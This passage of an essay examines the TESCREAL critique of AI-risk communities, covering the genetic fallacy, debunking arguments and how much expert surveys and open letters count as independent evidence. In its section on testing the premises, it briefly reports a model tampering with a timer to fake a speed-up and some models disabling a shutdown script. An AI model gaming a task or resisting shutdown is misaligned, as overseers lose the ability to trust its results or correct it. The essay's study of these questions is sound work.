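On the strict test, these six ties connect all seven movements, and six is the fewest that could. Removing cosmism would cut off Yudkowsky's two movements from the other four. A looser test counts anyone who posted regularly to the Extropian mailing list as an Extropian. This adds more ties, because Yudkowsky then links Extropianism to both singularitarianism and Rationalism, and Bostrom links it to longtermism. Gebru and Torres are therefore right that the movements share people, but the overlap depends on a handful of individuals, most of whom were on one mailing list in the 1990s.

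The overlap between LessWrong readers and effective altruists extends beyond their leaders. It is far greater than between two randomly chosen communities, though most people in either group could have had little to do with the other. In the 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, more than a quarter of about 1,600 respondents called themselves effective altruists, and over half said they were not. More respondents chose an engineered pandemic than an unfriendly AI as the catastrophe most likely to kill nine-tenths of humanity before 2100. These figures are old and come from volunteers, and LessWrong has since become much more occupied with AI. In Rethink Priorities' surveys from the later 2010s, only around a tenth of effective altruists had first heard of their movement through LessWrong.

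Grouping people by their funders puts the boundary in yet another place. Open Philanthropy also gave grants to Russell's centre and Bengio's institute, although neither belongs to any of the seven movements. A group defined by funding would include many university researchers from outside the movements and few cosmists.

### One set of assumptions

Brennan grants that the term is useful for describing what people in Silicon Valley take for granted, much as "liberal democracy" describes what Republicans and Democrats agree on. Both parties think that citizens should elect their leaders, that people may criticise those in power, and that the same laws should apply to everyone. A medieval peasant learning about American politics would notice how much the parties agree. In Brennan's view, debates about AI in Silicon Valley rest on a similar agreement, which insiders rarely notice because they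 mostly talk to each other.

Brennan lists four of the shared assumptions: human minds are not special or unique, the future is going to get very strange very quickly, AI is one of the technologies that will matter most to how it turns out, and intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. The first is hardly peculiar to the seven movements, since Turing held it and many philosophers and psychologists do too. The hope of settling the stars is more distinctive and has a clear line of descent through Bernal, Tsiolkovsky and Bostrom.

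Torres's later explanations come close to this reading. Sirius asked whether the people in Silicon Valley's boardrooms would really embrace the whole bundle, guessing that they would tend to be transhumanists but have no interest in trillions of future people. Torres agreed that many would not even use the word "transhumanist", but suspected that they would support re-engineering the human body, merging with AI and colonising space, calling this "the water that these people swim in". By contrast, Brennan observes in a footnote that many people in technology, including many who work on AI, have never heard of any of these ideologies.

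The two remarks are compatible, because people can absorb assumptions without learning where they came from. But this makes the claim difficult to test. Hardly anyone's denial would count against it, since people who have absorbed the assumptions are the least likely to notice them. One could test it by asking engineers about uploading, space settlement and human enhancement, without naming any movement, and comparing their answers with those of people in other professions. Without such figures, Torres's suspicion is a plausible impression from someone who spent years among these people.

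Other writers seem to have noticed the same thing and given it different names. Torres told Sirius that "TESCREALism" means essentially the same thing as Douglas Rushkoff's "the mindset" and the "tech right" of Richard Hanania, whom Torres describes as far-right. The journal article *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls it "up wing" thought, which treats intelligence-enhancing technology as the way to solve every other problem and to escape the quarrel between left and right. The term recalls FM-2030's 1973 book *Up-Wingers*. Habryka likes "Grey Tribe", which includes much of Silicon Valley as well as the Rationalists.

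Several observers with different politics have independently arrived at a similar description, so they are probably describing something real, but they disagree about what it includes. In Rethink Priorities' surveys, more than two-thirds of effective altruists place themselves on the left or centre left and only a few per cent on the right, so "tech right" leaves out most of a movement that Gebru and Torres include. "Up wing" is an awkward name for anyone who wants to stop the most advanced technology, as Yudkowsky does, and he is the person about whom Gebru and Torres most need the category to be right.

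### Yudkowsky, Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to the development of more powerful AI. Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up and thinks that those who delay it will be responsible for deaths that AI could have prevented. Gebru and Torres count them both as TESCREALists.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the movement closest to Andreessen's position. It began online in 2022, and its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos. The movement's name plays on "effective altruism", whose caution it mocks. According to Religion News Service, its supporters want rapid, unregulated development of AI, under the slogan "let it rip", and Verdon thinks that failing to accelerate is the real existential risk. An early e/acc website disclaimed any "affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure". The movement's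 founders argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of life and intelligence that capture and use more energy, and that free markets are the best way to produce them.

E/acc has no letter in the acronym, but Torres includes it in the bundle. Torres told Religion News Service that many effective altruists think society is not yet ready for superintelligence, while accelerationists think it is, but that both want to colonise space and build a civilisation spanning many galaxies. Torres compared the disagreement to a family dispute, which can be "vicious" even though relatives share nearly everything else.

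Some of the history supports Torres. In 1996 Yudkowsky was telling the Extropians to get to the Singularity as fast as possible, and an accelerationist could say the same today. Verdon even named his computing company Extropic, though the name suggests only that somebody had read the Extropians. The resemblance suggests that accelerationism is close to the position Yudkowsky abandoned, which would make it a more direct descendant of Extropianism than the fear of AI is.

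It is less clear that the two sides want the same thing. Brennan, speaking to the same reporter, disputed Torres's claim that transhumanists like Yudkowsky favour human extinction, and called him one of the most "profoundly anti-death" people they had ever met. Their disagreement is partly about personal identity. If an uploaded mind with someone's memories and character is still that person, humanity could survive in a future of uploads. Torres thinks it would not, and so regards as extinction a future that Yudkowsky regards as a rescue. But a movement that professes no affinity for the human mind would have no reason to object if none of the uploads had ever been human, and Yudkowsky would call that outcome a catastrophe.

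Andreessen fits the category less well than Verdon does. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) imagines a population of 50 billion people and, eventually, the settlement of other planets. But it also lists "existential risk" among the ideas it says are behind a campaign against technology, along with "tech ethics", which is roughly Gebru's field. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) notes the manifesto's creed-like sentences, one of which looks forward to "becoming fully human". Torres understandably regards the whole outlook as a secular religion, but a transhumanist creed would be unlikely to stop at being human.

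Brennan's account of Andreessen has also shifted. In 2024 Brennan counted the claim that the future will soon become very strange among the assumptions that Andreessen and Yudkowsky shared. By 2026 Brennan was objecting that Andreessen expects AI to be transformative only in the way the internet was, whereas many people in AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. If so, Andreessen shares fewer of the assumptions than Brennan said in 2024. Brennan still accepted some kinship, remarking that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran".

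Even if Andreessen and Yudkowsky share a set of background assumptions, those assumptions can't explain why only Yudkowsky fears AI, just as a belief in liberal democracy can't explain why somebody votes Republican. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June 2023), Andreessen argues that AI is a machine without goals that will not come alive any more than a toaster will. He is denying Yudkowsky's premises that an AI could have the wrong goals and resist correction. Arthur Samuel denied the same premises in his reply to Wiener, without drawing on any of the seven movements.

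Torres's own views also complicate the idea that the bundle explains the fear. They describe themself as an "ardent apostate" from the movement, yet they told Religion News Service that any attempt to bring about its utopia will end in human extinction. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres's reasons differ from Yudkowsky's. Torres expects even a successful AGI project to sideline and eliminate our species, because they don't count posthumans as its continuation. Torres first encountered the subject among transhumanists, so their case doesn't rule out descent, but it does show that someone can reject all seven movements and still believe that the race to build AGI threatens everyone alive.

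The network is the more useful meaning of "bundle" for explaining AI risk concern. It includes Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the people Habryka invites to Berkeley, and it helps explain how they found colleagues, money and an audience. Andreessen is at most on its edge, so his optimism doesn't count against this explanation. The shared assumptions are more useful for explaining the ambition to build AGI, and his optimism fits that explanation well. But even people within the network disagree about what should happen next. At some of the Bay Area parties Brennan goes to, about half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct. Brennan has friends who work at Anthropic and knows others who regard the company as part of the problem.

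## Whether a bad origin counts against an argument

Suppose that every disputed link in the genealogy held, so that an unbroken line ran from Galton through Huxley and the Extropians to the people who worry about AI today. Someone might then reason like this:

1. AI risk concern descends from eugenics.
2. Therefore, we should reject AI risk concern.

The second statement doesn't follow from the first. The simplest premise that would connect them is that we should reject every view that descends from eugenics. Few people would accept that premise if they had to state it.

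Gebru and Torres do not say that concern about existential risk is mistaken because of its origins. They conclude that the eugenicists' attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, "resulting in systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power", which is a claim about the movement's effects. Torres also believes that the race to build AGI threatens everyone, so Torres can hardly mean the genealogy as proof that there is nothing to fear. Readers mostly draw that inference themselves, though advice to "look under the hood" whenever someone mentions existential risk encourages it.

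### The genetic fallacy

Logicians call this mistake the genetic fallacy. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel warned against it in *An Introduction to Logic and Scientific Method* (1934), where it meant substituting the history of a science for an analysis of its logical structure. Teachers now use the term for any attempt to judge a belief by its causes, as Klement explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002). He imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a survey shows that she would otherwise lose. Her motive is no evidence that the position is wrong, just as her courage would be no evidence that it was right if it had cost her campaign donations.

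The genetic fallacy depends on a distinction between how someone came upon an idea and what justifies it. Ward (2010) says in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* that philosophers have widely agreed on the distinction's importance since at least 1938, when Hans Reichenbach published *Experience and Prediction*.

Yet a belief's origin is sometimes good evidence. If someone with normal eyesight saw the cat on the mat from a few feet away in daylight, the cat is probably on the mat. Klement points out that origins can support a belief much more easily than they can refute one. A magic eight ball gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, so it is right about half the time. Learning that a belief came from the toy therefore gives no reason to think it true or false. To conclude from its origin that a belief is false, someone would need a source that is wrong more often than it is right. Klement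 calls such sources "anti-reliable" and thinks they are rare.

Suppose a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true before we consider who believes it. If a group would believe it 80 per cent of the time whether or not it was true, their belief leaves the chance at 10 per cent. If they would believe it 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 40 per cent of the time when it was false, their belief raises the chance to about 18 per cent. Their belief lowers the chance only if they are more likely to believe the claim when it is false, and with the two figures reversed, the chance drops to about 5 per cent.

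Researchers can sometimes measure how much a source affects a conclusion. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 39 that found it harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. The origin of those reviews is a good reason to distrust them, because the authors' ties predicted their conclusions. A similar study of AI risk would compare the conclusions of researchers who have taken money from the movements with those of researchers who haven't. It would also have to account for funders choosing people who already agree with them.

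To use eugenics in the same way, a critic would need to show that ideas from eugenicists are more often wrong than other ideas on the same subject. That is true of their ideas about poverty and race, but not of everything they worked on.

### Eugenics and statistics

Three committed eugenicists built much of modern statistics, partly to study heredity. In 1886 Francis Galton compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents and showed that the children of unusually tall or short parents tend to be closer to the average than their parents. This was the origin of regression, and he introduced correlation two years later. Karl Pearson gave the correlation coefficient its standard form in the 1890s. In 1900 he devised the chi-squared test, which shows whether counts differ from their expected values by more than chance would explain. He became the first Galton Professor of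 Eugenics at University College London in 1911, and in 1925 he and Margaret Moul published a study in which they called Jewish immigrant children inferior to native ones.

R. A. Fisher, who took over the chair in 1933, introduced the term "variance" in a 1918 paper on why human relatives resemble each other. About a third of his major book on evolution, *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), concerns the low fertility of the upper classes and what it might do to civilisation.

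Correlation descends from eugenics much more directly than anything in the genealogy of AI risk concern does, because a eugenicist invented it for use in eugenics. If descent from eugenics were enough to discredit an idea, we would have to give up the statistical methods researchers use to test vaccines, and many of those they use to show that an algorithm discriminates by race.

Mathematics is largely a special case, because anyone can check a proof. This suggests that origins matter less when better evidence is available. But not everything in statistics is a proof, and eugenics influenced some of the choices the field's founders made.

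Pearson wanted to compare traits he could measure, such as height, with traits he could only sort into categories, such as eye colour or temperament. He assumed that behind the categories lay a hidden quantity that followed a bell curve, as height does. His former assistant, G. Udny Yule, objected that this was absurd for some data, such as a table of smallpox patients, in which the people who have died are all "equally dead". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in *Statistics in Britain* (1981) that Pearson's eugenics explains why he kept the method, which let him put the inheritance of minds and bodies on one scale. Pearson had used the method in 1903 on teachers' ratings of brothers and sisters. He found that siblings resembled each other as much in mental as in physical traits, and concluded that both were inherited to the same degree, although siblings also share a home.

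MacKenzie's history helps explain how a dubious assumption got into statistics and why Pearson defended it. But Yule had found the fault decades earlier, without that history, by asking what the method assumed about the data. The assumption would have been just as wrong for smallpox patients if Pearson had campaigned for racial equality.

### Debunking arguments

A more careful critic would stop claiming that a bad origin makes a belief false, and claim only that it leaves people without good reason to hold it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form:

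1. A certain process explains why someone holds a belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.
3. Therefore, the person's belief is unjustified.

A process fails to track the truth if it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true, as flipping a coin would. A debunking argument concludes only that such a belief is unjustified, and an unjustified belief can still be true. Someone who gives up the belief has no more reason to believe the opposite than they had before they formed it.

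The premise about causes is also hard to establish. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx developed his views on alienation because he had an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if this were true, a critic would still have to find flaws in Marx's reasons to refute him. The disease would undermine Marx's own belief only if it explained the belief so completely that good reasons played no part, and if he found none later.

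Showing that someone would have believed something else if their life had gone differently also does not debunk their belief. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have gone into physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no objection to relativity. Similarly, Yudkowsky might never have thought much about AI if he had not joined the Extropian mailing list. That explains why he took up the subject. To debunk his conclusions, a critic would have to show that the Extropians' influence explains them too, but his most important conclusion contradicted what he had believed as an Extropian.

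White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins by observing that some causes of a belief also justify it. He believes that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and that memory also justifies his belief. But most beliefs also have causes that don't justify them. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when learning about such causes should make us less confident. Her main example is the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later realised that philosophers of his generation from Oxford tended to accept the distinction between truths that depend on meaning and truths that depend on fact, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments.

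Vavova compares this with an imaginary experiment. A woman reads data on pet therapy for elderly patients, finds it overwhelmingly convincing and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell her that half the participants had first watched a video with hidden cues that made them misread the data. She has an even chance of being one of them. She can't reassure herself by thinking that pet therapy works and that she was lucky to see it, because her judgement of the data is in doubt.

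Vavova concludes from cases like these that we should revise a belief to the extent that we have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think we are mistaken. She rejects the stricter rule that we must revise a belief unless we can independently show that we are reliable, because hardly any belief would survive it. White suspects that worries about a belief's origin come down to disagreement with other intelligent people. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but we would still have reason to worry.

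Under Vavova's principle, someone who first learned about AI risk from former Extropians should look for independent evidence that such people are unreliable on this sort of question. Yudkowsky's early predictions about nanotechnology and AGI, which Ben Garfinkel criticised as overconfident, provide some. They are a good reason to distrust his dates and probabilities, but that reason doesn't depend on Huxley's membership of the Eugenics Society.

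### Testing the premises about machines

The argument for concern about AI risk has four premises, about capability, goals, resistance to correction and irreversibility. Each is a claim about what could happen, so evidence can support it or count against it. But people's motives could have distorted their judgement of each one, and not always in the same direction.

Wishful thinking is most likely to have affected the premise about capable machines. Extropians who hoped never to die needed the Singularity to arrive in their lifetimes. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute, and Kaj Sotala, who worked at the Singularity Institute, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found no evidence for the suspicion that forecasters put the date just before their own deaths. But more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead,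 whatever year the forecaster was writing in, and experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs. This is close to what a debunker needs, because a date that always stays the same distance away is probably not based on evidence. The pattern casts more doubt on the dates than on whether such machines are possible.

People who sell AI also have a motive to overestimate what machines will soon be able to do. DAIR mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now", for a price that it says Sam Altman put at seven trillion dollars. An executive raising money on that scale has at least as strong a motive as the Extropians had.

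Hope would have made transhumanists less likely to accept the premise about goals. People who long for a superintelligence want it to be benevolent, and Yudkowsky assumed for years that it would be. A debunker therefore has to point to some other motive. One possibility is the pleasure of being among the few who can save the world, which Torres says is common in the movements. Another is money, since some people earned their living by working on the problem after 2000. Such motives might well attach someone to the idea of a catastrophe. But working on asteroids or engineered viruses would have satisfied them too, so they don't explain why anyone focused on machines with the wrong goals.

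People can also now test the premise on real systems. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that an OpenAI model asked to make a program run faster had tampered with the timer instead. A person can confirm that the model did something its makers had not wanted without any opinion about transhumanism. The failure was small and somebody noticed it, and it doesn't show that more capable systems will have dangerous goals.

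The premise that machines may resist correction deserves the most suspicion because the movements influenced it most. In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang offered what amounts to a debunking explanation of it, suggesting that technology entrepreneurs imagine a superintelligence that sacrifices everything to a single goal because their own companies behave that way. This may well explain why the idea appealed to them. However, the result of Stuart Russell's calculation about the robot that fetches coffee does not depend on who does it.

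Chiang's suggestion is still useful because it draws attention to what the calculation assumes. Russell's robot consistently pursues one goal and gives no weight to anything else. Karnofsky questioned the same assumption in 2012, when he suggested that people might build tools rather than agents. Experiments can partly settle whether real systems behave like the robot. In 2025 Palisade Research, a Californian non-profit, reported that some OpenAI models had disabled a script that was going to shut them down, in a few cases after being told to allow the shutdown. Two researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when they clearly told the model that the shutdown took priority over its task. The behaviour may therefore have come from confusing instructions rather than anything like a wish to survive. Palisade belongs to a field that the movements did much to create,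 but other researchers could still check its result.

Torres's comparison with religious beliefs about the end of the world is the most obvious reason to doubt the premise about irreversible catastrophe. Thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844, and some left their crops in the fields. Every prediction of the end of the world has failed so far, which makes the people who make them look unreliable. This record is somewhat biased, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction, but it does show that people can become certain of approaching doom without good evidence. The strength of Yudkowsky's conviction is therefore weak evidence for the premise, and the case for it has to rest on whether people could regain control of machines more capable than themselves.

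The same suspicion applies to people who think the danger is small. Andreessen invests in AI companies and would lose money if governments restricted them. If AI boosters and doomers come from the same bundle, as Truthdig says, that origin can't be a reason to believe the boosters.

Critics of the movements also have motives. Researchers who study the harm that AI does now, as Gebru does, compete for attention and money with people who warn of extinction, so it would suit them if the warnings were hype. Torres spent about a decade in the movements before leaving, and people who leave a group sometimes need to believe the worst of it. But Gebru's warnings about language models do not depend on what she would like to be true, and Torres left partly because of arguments in population ethics that anyone can read. Kahane notes that there may be debunking explanations for the views on both sides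 of a dispute. When there are, we have to judge the views by the reasons each side gives.

### Testing the premises about value

Debunking arguments are more effective against beliefs about value than against empirical beliefs. Someone who doubts that a machine would resist correction can build one and test it. But someone who asks why a digital person's happiness matters as much as a human being's will eventually be told that it just seems so. According to Kahane, people have to rely on intuition when they run out of reasons. If an intuition is the only support for a belief, a good debunking explanation of that intuition leaves the belief unsupported.

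The belief that digital people matter morally is open to this kind of challenge. Some of the transhumanists who first wrote about enormous numbers of digital people hoped to upload their own minds, so they strongly wanted uploaded minds to matter. Anyone who holds the belief because it seemed obvious on the Extropian mailing list should therefore be less confident in it. There are also independent arguments for the belief, such as the claim that what matters in a mind is how it works, not what it is made of.

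Selection may also make an intuition seem more widespread than it is. Kahane takes an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people a lifetime of pleasant illusions, and most philosophers think our reluctance to enter it shows that pleasure is not all that matters. Many undergraduates are unconvinced, but few of them become philosophers. Something similar probably happens among longtermists, since a person who feels nothing about the loss of people who will never exist has little reason to join them or stay.

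Other longtermist beliefs are harder to explain away. Sidgwick and Ramsey thought that future people matter as much as present ones, but neither hoped to live among them as software. A longtermist could also easily debunk the opposite intuition. Derek Parfit pointed out that evolution explains why people prefer a great pain in the distant future to a lesser pain soon. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that we feel little for children in distant countries because our ancestors could never have met or helped such children. Our ancestors could also do little for people a thousand years in the future, so perhaps our indifference to them is an accident of evolution too.

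Kahane replies to Greene that this argument doesn't establish any particular conclusion. Evolution explains our concern for a nearby child just as well as it explains our indifference to a distant one. Someone who discounts both feelings might end up caring about everyone or no one. Likewise, a longtermist who debunks our indifference to distant generations has not shown that those generations matter.

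He makes a similar point about Peter Singer, who has suggested that people may oppose euthanasia because their society was Christian for two thousand years. Nietzsche would have said that Singer's own utilitarianism is a relic of Christianity. So it is hard to see how a critic could use the ancestry of longtermism against it without raising doubts about most other moral views, including the belief that all people are equal, which also has a partly religious history.

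Debunking a moral belief also depends on the controversial view that there is a moral truth independent of what people care about. If there is no such truth, it makes no sense to complain that an attitude fails to track it. Someone who thinks that values come from human attitudes can't object to longtermism in this way, but they can still object that it would justify terrible sacrifices, or that almost nobody would accept it after thinking it through. Torres's objection that longtermism treats people as containers for value doesn't depend on where longtermism came from.

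Even if the debunking of value beliefs succeeds, it mainly affects the version of AI risk concern that depends on counting future people.

### What an origin can tell us

Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief is worrying but does not justify giving the belief up. Yarandi argues that the person still has good reason to do something about the worry. Someone who accepts the premise about resisting correction might read its best critics, or ask researchers outside the movements to repeat an experiment.

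A belief's origin can also be a fair reply to one kind of argument. Suppose someone says that so many clever people would not be afraid of AI unless the danger were real. This uses the fact that people hold a belief as evidence that it is true, and Klement shows that a better explanation of why they hold it is a proper answer. If many of them learned it from the same few writers, that is a relevant reply, though it would not be if the person had argued directly for one of the four premises.

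A genealogy can also show who benefits from an idea. That cannot refute the idea, but it suggests where people may have exaggerated. A company that says its product is powerful enough to destroy the world is also advertising the product's power. Gebru and Torres make a fair claim of this kind when they charge that companies use such talk to evade accountability.

Looking for inherited assumptions is useful for the same reason that MacKenzie's history of statistics was. Yudkowsky once marked a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein along a line, and Bostrom used a similar drawing in *Superintelligence*. Both wanted to show that a machine might pass very quickly from the level of the least able person to that of the most able. Ranking minds on a single line owes something to the tradition of Galton and Spearman, and it is doubtful because computers could beat the world chess champion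 decades before they could hold a conversation. But the drawing also places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, and Galton, who thought the differences between people were immensely important, would have disagreed.

Amia Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, gives another reason to value genealogies in "Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking" (2019). She doubts that they usually succeed by showing that beliefs are unjustified. Often, she thinks, they show what a way of thinking does in the world, and that people could think and act differently. Much of Gebru and Torres's project fits this description. DAIR asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI, and naming the people who chose and funded that goal makes it look less inevitable. Gebru and Torres also propose an alternative, which is to build well-defined systems. This part of their work doesn't require showing that any premise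 about AI is false, so it would be unfair to accuse them of the genetic fallacy here.

Origins matter most when we are judging institutions. Founders choose an organisation's first staff and set its purpose, and their attitudes can affect whom it hires and whose problems it takes seriously long after they leave. Bostrom's 1996 message is irrelevant to whether a superintelligence would resist correction, but it is relevant to whether he was suited to lead an institute that advised governments on the future of humanity. The trial scheme that scored effective altruists partly by their IQ is relevant to whether the movement's leaders should decide how to spend large sums on behalf of everyone else. In 2020 University College London removed the names of Galton and Pearson from its buildings and lecture theatres, but it did not have to stop teaching correlation, which they had helped develop.

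## Shared origins and the weight of agreement

Many people who worry about AI have never worked through the argument. They believe it partly because Geoffrey Hinton does, or because hundreds of researchers signed a letter. That is a sensible way to form a view on a technical subject. But if the researchers all took the idea from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a reader who treats their opinions as independent is counting the judgment of two people many times. A shared origin can therefore weaken the evidence from expert agreement without refuting the claim.

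### Gurus, rumours and copied answers

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how someone who knows little about a subject should choose between experts who disagree. He objects to the obvious method of siding with the larger number, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even though each of them is right exactly as often as he is.

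Suppose a follower adopts a colleague's opinion only 40 per cent of the time, but just as often when the colleague is wrong as when he is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" and shows that their agreement still adds no evidence for the opinion. It adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the colleague is right. That could happen because they reached the belief separately, as when two scientists run different experiments, or because they listened to the colleague's reasons, thought of objections he had missed, and found that the objections failed.

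John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we treat experts as independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other.

Other philosophers shared this concern. Thomas Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), wrote that numbers "mean little in the absence of independence", even when everyone involved is generally reliable. Adam Elga, Kelly's opponent in a long debate over how far disagreement should change our minds, called much the same principle "completely uncontroversial".

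The principle has since become controversial. David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), rejects it and thinks Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey's objection, in her 2013 chapter "Disagreement and Belief Dependence", is more useful here. She distinguishes parroting a source from relying on it autonomously, which involves assessing the source's reliability, watching for contrary evidence and comparing the new belief with what one already knows. She thinks an autonomous person's agreement can count even if they got the belief from somebody else.

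In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Zach Barnett defends the older principle but accepts much of what Lackey says. In his main example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. If he copies blindly, his answer adds no evidence to hers. But suppose he checks the answers he copies, never spoils a correct one, and has an even chance of catching a mistake. If Beth is right five times in six, the odds in favour of her answer are 5 to 1. When Chad keeps it, the odds double to 10 to 1, since he would keep a wrong answer only half the time. If he had instead worked alone and been as reliable as Beth, their agreement would have made the odds 25 to 1.

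Barnett considers two opinions completely dependent when someone who knew how both people formed their views could predict one opinion from the other with certainty. This can happen without any copying. He imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90 per cent of the time and that nobody can misapply. They all judge a certain chicken to be male, while one person using an equally reliable method based on head movements judges it to be female. Barnett thinks an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions all use the same method, even though they may never have met.

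### Ten witnesses

Suppose a claim has a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, before anyone gives an opinion on it. Ten people then say they believe it. Each is twice as likely to believe it if it is true as if it is false, so hearing from any one of them doubles the odds.

If the ten experts reached their views independently, we double the odds ten times and get 1,024 to 9, or 99 per cent. If nine of them copied the tenth, we can double the odds only once and get 2 to 9, or 18 per cent. If they fall into three groups, each with an independent source, we double the odds three times and get 8 to 9, or 47 per cent. A report that ten out of ten experts agree would be true in all three cases.

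The example ignores Lackey's critical followers. Suppose nine people took the view from the tenth but examined it carefully enough that each one's agreement multiplies the odds by 1.2. The odds are then about 10 to 9, a probability of 53 per cent, slightly better than with three independent sources. However, this requires the nine to be good at spotting different mistakes, because if they would all miss the same flaw, their agreement counts only as much as one follower's.

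It also ignores dissenters. If the three groups of believers face two independent groups of sceptics, each of whom halves the odds, odds of 8 to 9 fall to 2 to 9. And we rarely know how reliable the witnesses are. With ten independent people, each only 1.1 times as likely to believe the claim if it is true as if it is false, the probability rises from 10 per cent to 22. Philosophers had argued for years about how much harm dependence does without putting numbers on it. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* estimates the harm using jury theorems, which are mathematical results about when a majority is more likely to be right than its members.

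### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures on what AI researchers believe come from AI Impacts, a research group with long-standing ties to MIRI, which has surveyed them since 2016. Its fourth survey, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the researchers' estimates of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18 per cent and the median was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. Just over half gave at least 10 per cent.

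Most of the researchers surveyed have probably never belonged to any of the seven movements, so the survey is better evidence of wider concern than a poll of LessWrong readers would be. But AI Impacts chose the question, and its wording closely resembles Bostrom's definition of existential risk. The movements may therefore have influenced the question without influencing the researchers' answers.

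About a tenth of the 19,874 people AI Impacts contacted replied, so those who gave a figure of at least 10 per cent number about 760. We don't know what the rest think. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the previous round because he thought many of the questions took the "AI-doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates the worry. The results may also be biased in the other direction, since AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to and employ some of the most alarmed people.

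The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098. It is hard to see why two such similar events should be 56 years apart. A forecast that changes this much with the wording is weak evidence, closer to the 1.1 in the example than to the 2.

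A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. As Portfolio points out, this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, since someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still worry more about something else. In that survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Most of the 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews polled in October 2026 also saw the main dangers in how people would use AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

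Some surveys reduce the experts' independence by design. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants saw a summary of the group's answers after each round and could revise their own. At the end, the experts judged that 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion would count as catastrophic, so these outcomes could be far smaller than extinction. Seeing the group's answers may have corrected some errors, but it also means that the final figures are not 272 separate judgements.

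### Open letters

Signatures are weaker evidence of independent opinion than survey answers, because signatories agree to words somebody else wrote. Also, nobody publishes a list of people who read a letter and refused to sign it.

Two letters from 2023 had links to the movements. The Future of Life Institute organised one, which called for a pause in training the largest models. The Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit that had received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy, organised the other, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* notes that Bengio signed the second letter, as did Hinton.

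More than 1,250 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026. The letter asks for less than the 2023 letters did. In the passages quoted in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, the signatories say society may need to buy time to deal with emerging risks but has no tools for slowing the whole field. Someone could sign the letter because they fear cyberattacks, without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

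But the reasons the signatories give are informative. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote about systems that perform superhuman feats of software engineering. He was in a position to observe this himself, so he didn't need Bostrom to tell him that machines were becoming more capable. His colleagues saw much the same systems, however, so their agreement with him may add little independent evidence.

### Reading, selection and money

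Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts gives some evidence of how shared reading relates to concern. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind the premise about resisting correction. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an anonymous blog post, highlights this figure and notes that the experts who knew most about AI safety theory tended to be the most worried.

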